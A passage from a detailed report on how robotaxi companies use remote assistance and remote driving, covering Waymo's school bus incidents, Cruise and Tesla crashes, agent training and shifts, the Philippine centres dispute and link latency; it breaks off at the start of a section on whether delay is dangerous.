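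Markey's office singled Tesla out for not disclosing how often its remote agents intervene, because an agent who can drive can do more harm than one who can only advise. Tesla also gave no figure for latency, the delay on the link, which is one of the main things an outsider would need to know to judge whether 10 mph is a safe limit. Aurora gave no latency figure either, but its trucks take only advice and have to stay safe if no answer comes.

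Some Chinese companies also allow remote driving. Miller wrote that Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide, two of the country's large robotaxi services, use remote operators who can drive the vehicles. McNamara similarly contrasted Waymo with unnamed "U.S. and Chinese companies". Neither is strong evidence alone, because Miller makes the point in a single sentence and McNamara was speaking for a competitor. The evidence for Baidu is stronger, because in 2020 the company demonstrated a 5G remote driving service that let a person take over a driverless car in an emergency. None of this shows how often the remote operators drive. They may well spend most of their time giving the same sort of advice as Waymo's agents.

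### Waymo's 2 mph tool

Waymo designed its exception for a car that has stopped on a fast road without getting fully onto the shoulder. A specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt the car to move forward a short distance, at 2 mph and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. At that speed, moving over by the width of a lane might take 15 metres of travel, or about 17 seconds, far less time than a roadside crew would need to arrive.

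McNamara described the tool immediately after writing that no human could start driving a Waymo remotely. Whether both statements are true depends on what "prompt" means. If the agent only asks the ADS to creep forward, and the ADS would still brake for a person who stepped out in front, the agent is giving unusually specific advice. If the agent's command moves the car regardless of what the ADS detects, the agent is performing a small part of the dynamic driving task, which amounts to remote driving at 2 mph. Under the test that Shi and colleagues propose, the answer depends on where the command enters the software, but McNamara did not specify this in the letter.

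Waymo described a tool that moves a car forward from a fast lane to the shoulder beside it, without letting the remote agent steer freely. The Tesla in Houston needed to get out of a dead end, and turning around in one generally requires a driver to reverse and keep changing the steering, so the match is looser than Electrek's claim that the tool was meant for almost exactly this situation. Tesla's direct control is broader than Waymo's tool in both direction and steering, and is five times as fast.

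In February 2026 McNamara wrote that nobody had used Waymo's tool outside training. This suggests that Waymo's cars rarely stop where the tool is needed, or that Waymo prefers other remedies when they do. It also means that Waymo had no experience using the tool in traffic, where other cars might pass within a metre or two at 65 mph.

Waymo's cars now need this tool less often because the company has paused its freeway trips. Freeways are the obvious place to use it because they have continuous shoulders, though the cars can still use other fast roads. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's freeway driving after its cars repeatedly entered construction zones, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then paused freeway trips everywhere it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles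 County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

### What direct control gains and what it costs

The case for direct control is clearest when a car needs a manoeuvre that its software can't perform. A Waymo employee told a 911 dispatcher in California that the highway patrol had turned everyone around, "but unfortunately our car is not able to turn around". thevergetoday's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters to move its robotaxis* quotes the recording, which TechCrunch obtained. The employee wanted officers at the scene to get in and drive the car away. Suggesting a path doesn't help if the ADS will not drive it, but a remote driver could perhaps have turned the car around at walking pace, so the officers wouldn't have had to move it.

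Emergency workers have moved Waymo's cars on other occasions too. Waymo knows of two cars that they switched out of driverless mode and drove by hand during the worst of the San Francisco power failure. In the Austin case, an officer drove a Waymo into a garage after a shooting. The car had been blocking an ambulance, whose crew looked for another route, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026), though officials reported no serious consequences.

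It is less clear that direct control would have helped much in Austin, where the episode lasted under three minutes. Under rules like Tesla's, a remote agent would have had to connect, try the other measures and pass the connection check before driving a car among frightened people at night. The agent might have saved a minute, or might reasonably have decided that the officer at the scene could see better.

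An officer can take over only if the car has controls a person can use. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a person inside has to move it with a joystick on the touchscreen (Tsui, September 2026, *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick*). Few police officers will have practised this. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel either, and Zoox has ruled out remote driving, so it relies more on its software to move a car out of the way. As more fleets drop manual controls, remote driving will probably become more attractive as a backup.

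The main technical drawback of remote driving is that the driver depends on the link. Markey's office cites 2019 research suggesting that a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 mph and about 0.27 metres at 2 mph. If the driver takes another second to react, the car travels a further 4.5 metres at 10 mph but only 0.9 metres at 2 mph.

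A speed cap therefore does more to limit damage than to prevent contact. A crash at 10 mph has a ninth of the energy of one at 30 mph, and a crash at 2 mph has a twenty-fifth of the energy of one at 10 mph. But agents take control where the car is stuck, often with obstacles close on both sides. In an alley with half a metre to spare, a delay that would hardly matter on an empty road can cause a scrape.

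If a Motional vehicle loses the link altogether, the ADS moves the car to a safe position or keeps it in one. A remotely driven Tesla that loses the link has to stop or return control to the ADS, which had already failed to solve the problem. Stopping from 10 mph takes only a few metres, but the car may then block more of the road than before.

The connection check reduces this risk but makes the tool unavailable when the network is poor. A large crowd can overload mobile networks and a power cut can shut them down, and in either case many robotaxis may need moving at once. A company with direct control can send out fewer crews on ordinary days, but it still needs crews for when the network fails.

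Allowing remote driving also creates a security risk. Interiano argued that neither Aurora's staff nor an intruder can drive its trucks from outside, because the trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration. That is a good argument as far as the remote assistance system goes, but an attacker who managed to alter the driving software itself wouldn't need a remote-driving function.

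Tesla and Waymo both protect their agents' accounts with encrypted connections and logins that require a physical security device. An intruder who got into a Waymo agent's account could send false answers and bad paths, some of which the ADS would reject, while one who got into a Tesla agent's account might be able to drive a car at up to 10 mph, unlock its doors or send it to a new destination. Tesla's software assigns cars to agents, which should stop an intruder from choosing a particular car. Tesla's limits on speed and acceleration would also help if the car enforces them itself rather than relying on the operations centre.

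Attackers can also exploit advice-only systems. An intruder who could not control the cars directly might still leave dozens of them waiting at junctions by withholding answers, or send them on detours by marking open lanes as closed.

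## When remote help is wrong, late or not enough

All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would reject bad advice from a remote agent. Five weeks before Waymo gave that assurance, one of its cars in Austin drove past a stopped school bus after an agent gave it a wrong answer. Markey's office cited the case as a reason to doubt the assurance.

### The school bus in Austin

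The preliminary facts come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes, but cannot order anyone to make them.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear, dry weather, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the folding stop signs on the driver's side, were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no median, and Texas law required approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped.

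An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed in the lane to the Waymo's right. Then an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody crashed.

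This is almost the reverse of what the companies described to Markey. The software had correctly stopped the car, and a person's answer set it moving again. The request also seems to have been blocking, since the car did not move until the reply came.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had shown the agent outdated images, and whether the agent held an American driving licence. A slow connection seems an unlikely explanation, because the bus had been standing long enough for four cars to pass it and a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter. The lack of an American licence also seems unlikely, because the agent worked in Michigan.

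The wording of the question may have contributed to the error. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so a bare "No" doesn't show which one the agent was answering. The agent may also have seen other cars driving past and assumed that the bus was not loading. Shepardson, in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), wrote that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to send the question. The NTSB gives only the order of events, but if Shepardson is right, human drivers who illegally passed the bus contributed to the software's uncertainty.

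### What the vehicle can check

The path past the bus in Austin was apparently clear, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. Waymo's claim that its ADS refuses unsafe paths may therefore have been true that morning.

The law on school buses protects children whom the sensors may not be able to detect yet because the bus is hiding them. A car that waits until it detects a child has less time to brake. To follow the law, the ADS had to determine whether the bus's signals were on, and it had sent the agent that question.

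A San Francisco case from January 2024 may follow the same pattern. A Waymo waiting at a junction moved off while its light was red, then braked when it detected a moped crossing in front of it. The rider braked too, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car. According to Waymo's federal crash report, reprinted as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024), there was no contact and nobody reported an injury.

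Others have since said that the car started because of a remote agent's input. Waymo mentioned neither a request nor an agent in its report, so this incident is much weaker evidence than the school bus case. If they are right, the ADS accepted advice to enter on red but still braked for the moped. The braking prevented a collision, but the rider still fell.

A hypothetical example shows how much an agent's answer can change the ADS's estimate. The ADS puts the chance that a bus's signals are on at 60%, and agents answer such questions correctly 99 times in 100. If the agent answers "No", the chance falls to about 1.5%, and driving past looks reasonable. If the ADS had started at 95%, the chance would still be about 16% after the same answer, which is far too high to drive past. Waymo has not said how sure its car was.

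The 1.5% also holds only if the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. But the agent sees the scene through the car's cameras, so glare or a blocked view could mislead both. If agents were wrong one time in five on the scenes that confuse the software, there would still be a 27% chance that the signals were on after an agent answered "No".

Asking remote staff would be of little use if the ADS rejected every answer that conflicted with its own assessment. But it can treat "Yes" and "No" differently, because staying behind a stop line that doesn't apply delays the car by about a minute, while passing a loading bus could kill a child. A company could require a second agent to confirm any answer that would let a car pass a school bus, or it could keep the car stopped until the stop arms fold in. These measures would take more staff time and sometimes leave cars blocking the road beside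 a bus that is only parked.

### What the other drivers excuse

Five human drivers passed the same bus, at least four of them while the Waymo was stopped in the road, which might have made them wonder why it had stopped. So the agent's mistake was not unusual, and an average human driver in the Waymo's place might well have done the same.

This excuses the agent more than it excuses Waymo. The other drivers had a few seconds to react while moving, whereas the agent had a view from a stationary car and a specific question to answer. Waymo had designed both the question and the way its car used the reply. The car was already obeying the law and only had to stay where it was. The driver behind may have taken the car pulling away as a sign that it was safe to go.

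The lack of a crash is weak evidence that the manoeuvre was safe. Most drivers who pass a loading bus probably hit nobody, because usually no child steps out at that moment.

### The recall and the later incidents

NHTSA was already investigating Waymo when the agent gave that answer. It had opened case PE25013 on 17 October 2025, after a news report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo came out of a side street towards the right side of a bus, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side while children were getting off. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

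Waymo traced the behaviour to its software, not to its agents. It had designed the ADS to keep out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. A release deployed widely in mid-September 2025 changed how the ADS predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

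The Austin school district counted more illegal passes. Its letter, which NHTSA placed in its case file, listed 19 since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the Waymo and was still in the road when it drove past. Five happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that the updates were in place. Waymo was still installing the new software until 17 November, so some of those five may have involved cars that did not have it yet, in which case its assurance to the district was premature.

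The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools while children were travelling to and from them. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped or planned to, and whether it would issue a recall. Waymo issued the recall but refused to suspend service.

A remote agent gave the wrong answer on East Oltorf Street eight weeks after Waymo finished the update. The update stopped the ADS from prioritising clearing the road for the bus over staying stopped. It could not help much once the agent had told the car that there was no bus with active signals. Waymo wrote that the release also contained "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses but didn't list them, so outsiders can't tell whether the car now sends more questions to agents as a result.

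The NTSB lists a later violation, on 14 January, that involved a bus on a special-needs route. It then added another from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. The NTSB has not described an agent playing any part in either, so the earlier January case remains the only school bus violation publicly linked to remote assistance.

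In November 2026, NHTSA closed PE25013 and began a recall query, which examines whether an earlier recall worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will look for the causes of those later incidents, which could show whether the agent's mistake was a one-off.

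Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but the cars had few school buses to pass for part of that time because schools close for the summer.

Peña said Waymo was confident that it was safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). But in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record of school bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

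The public figures don't show whether Waymo's cars illegally pass stopped school buses more often than human drivers do. Harris (2026), in *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, writes that about 8,000 drivers illegally passed Austin school buses between mid-August and 10 February. The district had issued Waymo 25 tickets by early March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), or roughly one for every 320 illegal passes. Waymo did worse than people if its cars made up less than one in 320 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and better if they made up more. A fleet of a few hundred cars that drive most of the day could be above or below that share.

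The comparison with human drivers matters less for remote assistance than for Waymo's overall record. A badly worded question or a weak rule for using the answer can affect every car in a fleet, whereas careless human drivers make their mistakes one at a time. Waymo can also correct such a fault in all of its cars at once.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the January incident. Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear in early 2027 at the earliest.

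### Help after a collision

An agent's advice can also arrive too late, as it did in the crash that ended Cruise's driverless service. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

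Cruise's remote agents in Scottsdale, Arizona, received a three-second video, but the car had already begun to pull over by the time it appeared on their screens (Mathews, 2024, *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale*). At 5 mph a car covers 20 feet in less than three seconds, so an agent who watched the whole clip might have found the manoeuvre already finished. The agents could probably have helped only if the car had stayed still until one of them looked.

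It remains unclear what the agents saw. Cruise interviewed two of them about a week later but had laid them off by the time its law firm, Quinn Emanuel, wanted to speak to them, so the firm had to rely on an employee's notes. Two other people gave accounts that the firm could not verify and that seemed to contradict other evidence. A longer, 14-second video circulated in the control room that evening, and one agent left for a walk after watching it. Cruise's staff did not learn that the car had dragged the woman until early the next morning, when the complete footage had uploaded.

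Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, is otherwise thorough. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. But Cruise had hired it to find out what the company had told regulators, and it left the safety of the cars and of Cruise's operations to engineers. The firm did not consider the missing interviews essential. That may be right for the question of disclosure, but the agents' recollections would have helped anyone trying to improve remote assistance.

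On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica. She had got out of a car in a queue near an elementary school and hurried into the road between two vehicles. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked, which the company says slowed it to less than 6 mph before contact. The girl fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The Waymo stopped in its lane almost immediately after the collision, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

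An agent in Novi then called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The NTSB mentions no request for remote help before the impact, and there would have been no time to answer one.

After the Santa Monica collision, unlike in Cruise's case, a person was involved in the response before the car moved again. Waymo's cars normally pull over without waiting for an agent, so it is unclear why this one stayed where it was. Its software may treat a collision with a pedestrian differently, or may not have planned a move on its own.

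These two crashes suggest that the car's default action matters more than how quickly the agent responds. When someone may be under the car, the safest default is usually to stay still and let a person look. On a freeway, the same default could leave a damaged car in fast traffic. The ADS therefore has to identify the type of collision before anyone can advise it, and Cruise's software got this wrong.

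### When advice is not enough

In the Austin shooting of March 2026, described earlier, the car caused a problem by staying still. It had been picking up a passenger near the scene and was partway through a U-turn when it stopped sideways across the road, with an ambulance behind it. Axios describes the car as caught between two things it was trying to do.

Axios doesn't mention a request from the car or a path suggestion from an agent. The police officer reached Waymo's staff by scanning a code on the side of the car, and the help they gave the officer worked.

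An agent could in principle have proposed finishing the U-turn, but the ADS would still have had to confirm that the path was clear, at night, with frightened people near the car. This check protects pedestrians when an agent makes a careless suggestion, but it can also stop the car from following a sensible one. Human drivers handle such situations by edging forward and trusting others to step aside. Koopman told Axios that humans have an "amazing ability to muddle through" unfamiliar situations, where machine learning performs worst.

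Cooper Lohr, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, called the blocked ambulance "an unacceptable operational failure" and argued that any system that can't handle sirens in a crisis should come off the roads until its maker proves that it can. That would be a severe response to such a short delay, but the outcome depended on an officer being nearby and free to deal with the car. During the San Francisco power failure, far more cars needed help at once.

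### Mistakes at the controls

In Tesla's crashes under remote control, by contrast, the operator's mistake moved the car directly. In July 2025 a Tesla in Austin would not go forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for support. A remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In the January 2026 takeover described earlier, the car hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. In May an operator trying to get the car out of the dead end in Houston drove it onto a grassy slope, where it hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

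Each of the two Austin cars had a monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Neither monitor prevented the crash, perhaps because each expected the remote operator to be watching.

An ADS checking a suggested path should detect a fence or a barricade. If the operators had only been able to suggest a path, the software might have refused it, but the cars would then have stayed stuck. The stump is a harder case because the grass may have hidden it from the car's cameras too.

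Tesla had reported five crashes involving remote driving by October 2026. Companies don't file crash reports about interventions that go well, which is why, as Electrek remarked, every remote intervention in Tesla's reports ended in a collision. The reports therefore don't show what share of Tesla's remote driving led to a crash. Electrek cited estimates that Tesla had about 16 active cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston in June, so five such crashes are more worrying than they would be in a fleet the size of Waymo's.

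A wrong answer from remote staff can be more dangerous than a mistake made while driving the car remotely. In one of the Tesla crashes, a remotely driven car hit a stump at 2 mph and damaged its bumper. In Michigan, an agent who was not driving the car gave a wrong answer that sent it past a bus that was loading children.

### How often agents are wrong

None of the seven companies has published an error rate for its agents. Outsiders can't calculate one from the known mistakes because they don't know how many requests the agents answer.

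Even if only one answer in 1,000 is wrong, the imaginary fleet whose agents answer 100 requests an hour would receive more than two wrong answers a day. Most would do no harm, because the ADS would reject the advice or the mistake would only cause a detour. The few harmful ones would be those that the ADS had no good way to check and that put somebody at risk.

A company could measure its own error rate at fairly low cost by having a second agent answer a sample of old requests without seeing the original replies, and sending the disagreements to an expert. It could also report the rate separately for questions where a wrong answer is dangerous, such as those about school buses, red lights and railway crossings. An average over all requests would hide errors on these questions among thousands of answers to easy ones, such as whether a cabin is clean.

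Federal crash reports are a poor source of information about remote advice. Waymo's report on the fallen moped rider lists the type of driver or operator as "None", which is accurate for a car that drives itself but doesn't show whether remote staff gave advice. Tesla's reports on the two Austin crashes also did not list the operator type as remote. A wrong answer from remote staff need not appear in these reports if it doesn't lead to a crash.

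The agent's "No" in Austin was such an answer. Austin has cameras on all its school buses, which Koopman notes is why most reports about Waymo and school buses come from there. In Atlanta, such reports depend on a bystander seeing the incident.

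## Who the remote agents are and how far away they can be

The agent who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus worked in Michigan. Critics have focused far more on the agents in the Philippines, who make up about half of Waymo's total, partly because the other six companies that answered Senator Markey keep their agents in the United States. In their letters, the companies also describe how they hire, train and assess agents, and these practices probably affect the quality of the advice more than distance does.

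### Hiring and training

The companies look for different kinds of people. Tesla prefers applicants who have worked in ride-hailing and know the local traffic rules, and Aurora has retrained some of its commercially licensed drivers. May Mobility requires experience in remote operations and strongly prefers a degree in a related field. Waymo tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, which makes sense for people who read traffic signals on a screen and judge whether a car will fit through a gap.

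Most of the companies also check driving records. Aurora asks for at least five years of driving history, Waymo for five years with a clean record, and Tesla for three years with an American licence. Motional's agents all hold American licences except a few who cannot get one because of a physical disability, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. That exception seems reasonable, since agents need to know the rules of the road but don't physically drive the car.

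Motional's training takes about 60 days and includes classroom lessons, practice on a closed course and supervised work. May Mobility's trainees start with several days of classes and also practise in simulations. They must pass an assessment before they help a real vehicle, first on private roads and then in traffic. Waymo's training for each certification includes replays of recorded events, and agents must recertify every six months. A new agent who only checks cabins may be ready much sooner than one who suggests paths.

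### Shifts, breaks and drug tests

Four of the companies told Markey how long their agents work.

| Company | Typical shift | Breaks | Drug and alcohol checks after hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and other breaks, away from the desk | Tests if a manager suspects a problem |
| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes, daytime | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch | Questionnaire and a manager's assessment before each shift |
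| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch | Random tests, and tests on suspicion or after an accident |
| Waymo | 9 hours, including overnight | Agents log out when they need to | Random tests of 45% of agents every three months, and tests on suspicion |

If Waymo selects a new random 45% of agents each time, an agent has about a 91% chance of being tested at least once in a year. May Mobility agents report on a questionnaire whether they are rested and sober, so the check depends on honest answers and an observant manager.

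Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four a week, for an average of 42 hours. Two shifts cover a full day, which suits trucks that run around the clock. Most of May Mobility's agents finish at 6 p.m. Interiano did not specify how often Aurora's agents take breaks. May Mobility's agents get a break after little more than an hour.

Long shifts can affect judgement, and so can having too little to do. *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of a state bill by the California Assembly Committee on Transportation, summarises a study by Bogg and Birrell of people supervising automated vehicles. Those with as few as three vehicles tended to micromanage and mistake normal driving for a problem. They were watching continuously, which Waymo's agents don't do, so the result may not apply to people who wait for requests. Still, it suggests that a quiet night shift isn't necessarily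 easy.

McNamara argued that Waymo's short exchanges help with fatigue because an agent can log out between them. But the agent also has to understand a new street, often in a different city, every time. One person in Tener and Lanir's study compared joining a single session to landing from nowhere. Doing this all day might be more tiring than following one vehicle.

All seven companies log their agents' sessions, so each could check whether mistakes become more common late in a shift, but none has published such a comparison.

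### Correct answers and fast answers

Waymo measures its agents' correctness and the time they spend on a request. Team leads coach agents every month and review a sample of their work. Motional similarly measures whether agents complete interactions successfully and how long they take to connect and resolve a request.

A company has good reason to care about handling time, because it affects how long a car blocks a junction and how many agents the company needs. But an agent can save time most easily by looking at less, for example by not rewinding the video to see what happened before the car stopped.

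Speed is also much easier to measure than correctness. Software can time every answer, but somebody usually has to review an answer to tell whether it was right. Suppose one agent gets one answer in 200 wrong, another gets one in 100 wrong, and a team lead reviews 50 answers from each. The chance of finding no mistakes is about 78% for the first agent and 61% for the second. The team lead could easily conclude that the two are equally accurate, but could see even a small difference in speed from the timings.

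The problem could be worse when agents approve the vehicle's own plans, as they do at Motional and May Mobility. If 98 plans in 100 are sensible, an agent who approves all of them without looking will be right 98% of the time and will answer faster than agents who check. A company could catch this by mixing in old requests whose plans it knows to be bad. None of the seven companies described doing so.

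Waymo immediately decertifies an agent who makes a mistake, and the agent must complete remedial training before returning to live work. This should encourage agents to be careful and take their time, though it may also discourage them from admitting mistakes that nobody else has noticed. Aurora investigates how an error happened and may change its tools or procedures. That seems the better response to a case like the school bus, where the wording of the question may have contributed to the error, because retraining one agent would not change the question for other agents.

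McNamara did not explain how Waymo weighs correctness against speed. Waymo could stop scoring speed on questions where a wrong answer could hurt someone, and keep scoring it on tasks such as cabin checks.

### What TÜV SÜD's audit covered

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that its remote assistance programme had passed TÜV SÜD's audit. The auditors checked whether agents were assisting or driving, and reviewed the company's training and working practices. McNamara later added that the auditors had observed training and daily operations, and that the audit had included cybersecurity.

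This is useful evidence that Waymo has sensible procedures and follows them. But neither Waymo's announcement nor McNamara's letter gives any results for accuracy, latency or fatigue, or compares the American centres with the Philippine ones. McNamara wrote that the auditors visited "a Remote Assistance facility", so they may have seen only one of the four.

The audit was also limited by the guidance it used, the AVSC's 2023 best practice. Markey complained that this document did not identify the safety risks that remote assistance might introduce. The AVSC did not publish its guidance on training and assessing agents until August 2026, nine months after Waymo announced the audit's result.

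Two months after the announcement, the agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer about the school bus. One mistake doesn't discredit the audit, since even a well-run centre will make some. But outsiders can't work out the agents' error rate from the fact that Waymo passed.

### The dispute over the Philippines

Waymo's remote agents work from centres in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities. The overseas agents need a valid Philippine driving licence, a clean driving record and English at level B2, roughly upper intermediate. Contractors help oversee them, under Waymo's direct supervision. The Event Response Team in the United States handles collisions and emergencies.

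Markey said at the February hearing that "having people overseas influencing American vehicles is a safety issue," as quoted in SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). Some Republicans share this concern. Representative Buddy Carter asked the Transportation Department to investigate the Philippine staff, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

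#### Road knowledge

In its March report, Markey's office argued that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American one because the rules of the road differ. McNamara had written in February that Waymo trains its overseas agents on local road rules, but Markey's office did not consider this enough.

Markey's concern is reasonable, since someone who learned to drive in Manila may never have seen a school bus with folding stop signs. But an American licence is also a fairly weak safeguard. The agent who answered the question about the Austin bus was in Michigan, and a Michigan licence wouldn't show that its holder knew Texas law. A test on the rules of each city an agent serves would be more relevant than a licence from either country, and Waymo could publish the questions and the pass mark.

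Waymo could also settle much of the argument by comparing error rates at its American and Philippine centres for the same types of request. It has not published this comparison.

Keeping the Event Response Team in the United States helps only with work that Waymo classes as complex or urgent. The question about the school bus needed only a one-word answer, but getting it wrong was probably more dangerous than mishandling a call to a towing company. Waymo has not disclosed whether its Philippine agents answer such questions.

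#### Security and privacy

In a letter to Waymo on 3 February, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) warned that hostile actors might seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". That seems exaggerated for Waymo, because its cars start the exchanges, its software assigns each request to an agent, and only the American team can use the 2 mph tool. People who seized an overseas centre could still send false answers to many cars, but so could people who seized one in Arizona. Waymo restricts entry to its centres with badges and bans personal devices from the operations floor.

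Markey's privacy concern is harder to dismiss. Agents abroad may be subject to foreign data-protection laws instead of American ones. Waymo's simplest requests include checking whether a cabin is empty or clean, which presumably means looking at pictures of the interior. McNamara did not say who does these checks or which country's law would protect the pictures. May Mobility streams raw data to agents but reduces this risk by not keeping it after the session ends.

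#### Jobs and night shifts

Markey also objected that Waymo was trying to replace taxi and ride-hailing drivers. McNamara answered that the roughly 70 agents on duty are few compared with the mechanics, electricians and other workers Waymo's fleet needs in American cities. That is true, but it doesn't explain why half of the agents have to be abroad.

One possible reason is the time difference, though McNamara wrote only of a global service around the clock. In winter, a shift from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. in California runs from 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. in Manila, so Philippine agents could cover the American night while they are wide awake. If Waymo also has them cover the American day, they have to work through their own night.

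#### Whether an adviser can be a driver

After the hearing, Koopman raised a different objection in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. Koopman noted that Peña had not clearly denied that the Philippine agents were drivers, and argued that a single additional input could be enough to make someone a driver. On this view, a Waymo car that asks for help might drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed, but a person must supervise it constantly.

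McNamara wrote in the letter that agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", which is close to the written denial Koopman wanted. Level 2 also seems a poor description of the exchange between the agent and the car, because the agent has no duty to watch the road or intervene. Koopman's argument is strongest when a car waits for an answer and then acts on it, as the Waymo did behind its stop line in Austin.

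The May 2026 version of California's bill SB 1246 would have required agents who only give advice to be in the United States and hold a California licence. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation objected that this would exclude Americans living in other states. It also argued that remote assistants should not need an American licence, because they do not perform the dynamic driving task. The final law, which takes effect in July 2028, applies the location and licence rules to remote drivers, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). Waymo can therefore probably keep its Philippine agents as long as they only advise.

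A bill in the US House of Representatives is stricter about driverless trucks and other commercial vehicles. It would require remote drivers, dispatchers, and remote assistants who perform parts of the driving task to be in the United States, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

### What latency does to advice

Markey also objected to overseas staff because of delay. Companies usually give latency, the delay on the link, in milliseconds (ms), or thousandths of a second. Latency excludes the agent's thinking time. The companies gave these figures in their letters or in later correspondence with Markey's office.

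| Company | Latency | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms | Median, one way |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms | Median, one way |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | Usual range, one way; worst case 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | One way |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to agent, 80 ms from agent to vehicle | Each direction separately |
| Zoox | 333 ms | Worst case |
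| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed | None |

These figures aren't enough to rank the companies. Waymo's are medians, so half of its signals take longer, by an unknown amount. Markey's office criticised the worst cases at May Mobility and Zoox, but Waymo gave no worst case, and its slowest signals could well be slower than theirs.

At Motional, the vehicle's side of the exchange appears to be slower than the remote agent's, perhaps because video takes longer to process and send than a short reply. Doubling a one-way figure may therefore give the wrong round-trip time. For Motional it would give 600 or 160 ms, depending on the direction, while the actual round trip takes about 380 ms.

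#### Whether distance matters

McNamara wrote that physical distance matters much less than "network distance", meaning the route a signal takes through the network. Waymo's two American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. Markey's office replied that the Philippine centres' latency is two-thirds higher, which undermines McNamara's claim.

A rough calculation shows that both are partly right. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so 1,000 miles adds only about 8 ms, which is hard to notice in a total of 150 ms. But Manila is about 11,200 kilometres from San Francisco, which adds at least 56 ms. Undersea cables don't follow the shortest route, so distance probably accounts for more than half of the 100 ms gap between Waymo's American and Philippine centres, and better equipment could not remove that part.

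#### Whether the delay is dangerous

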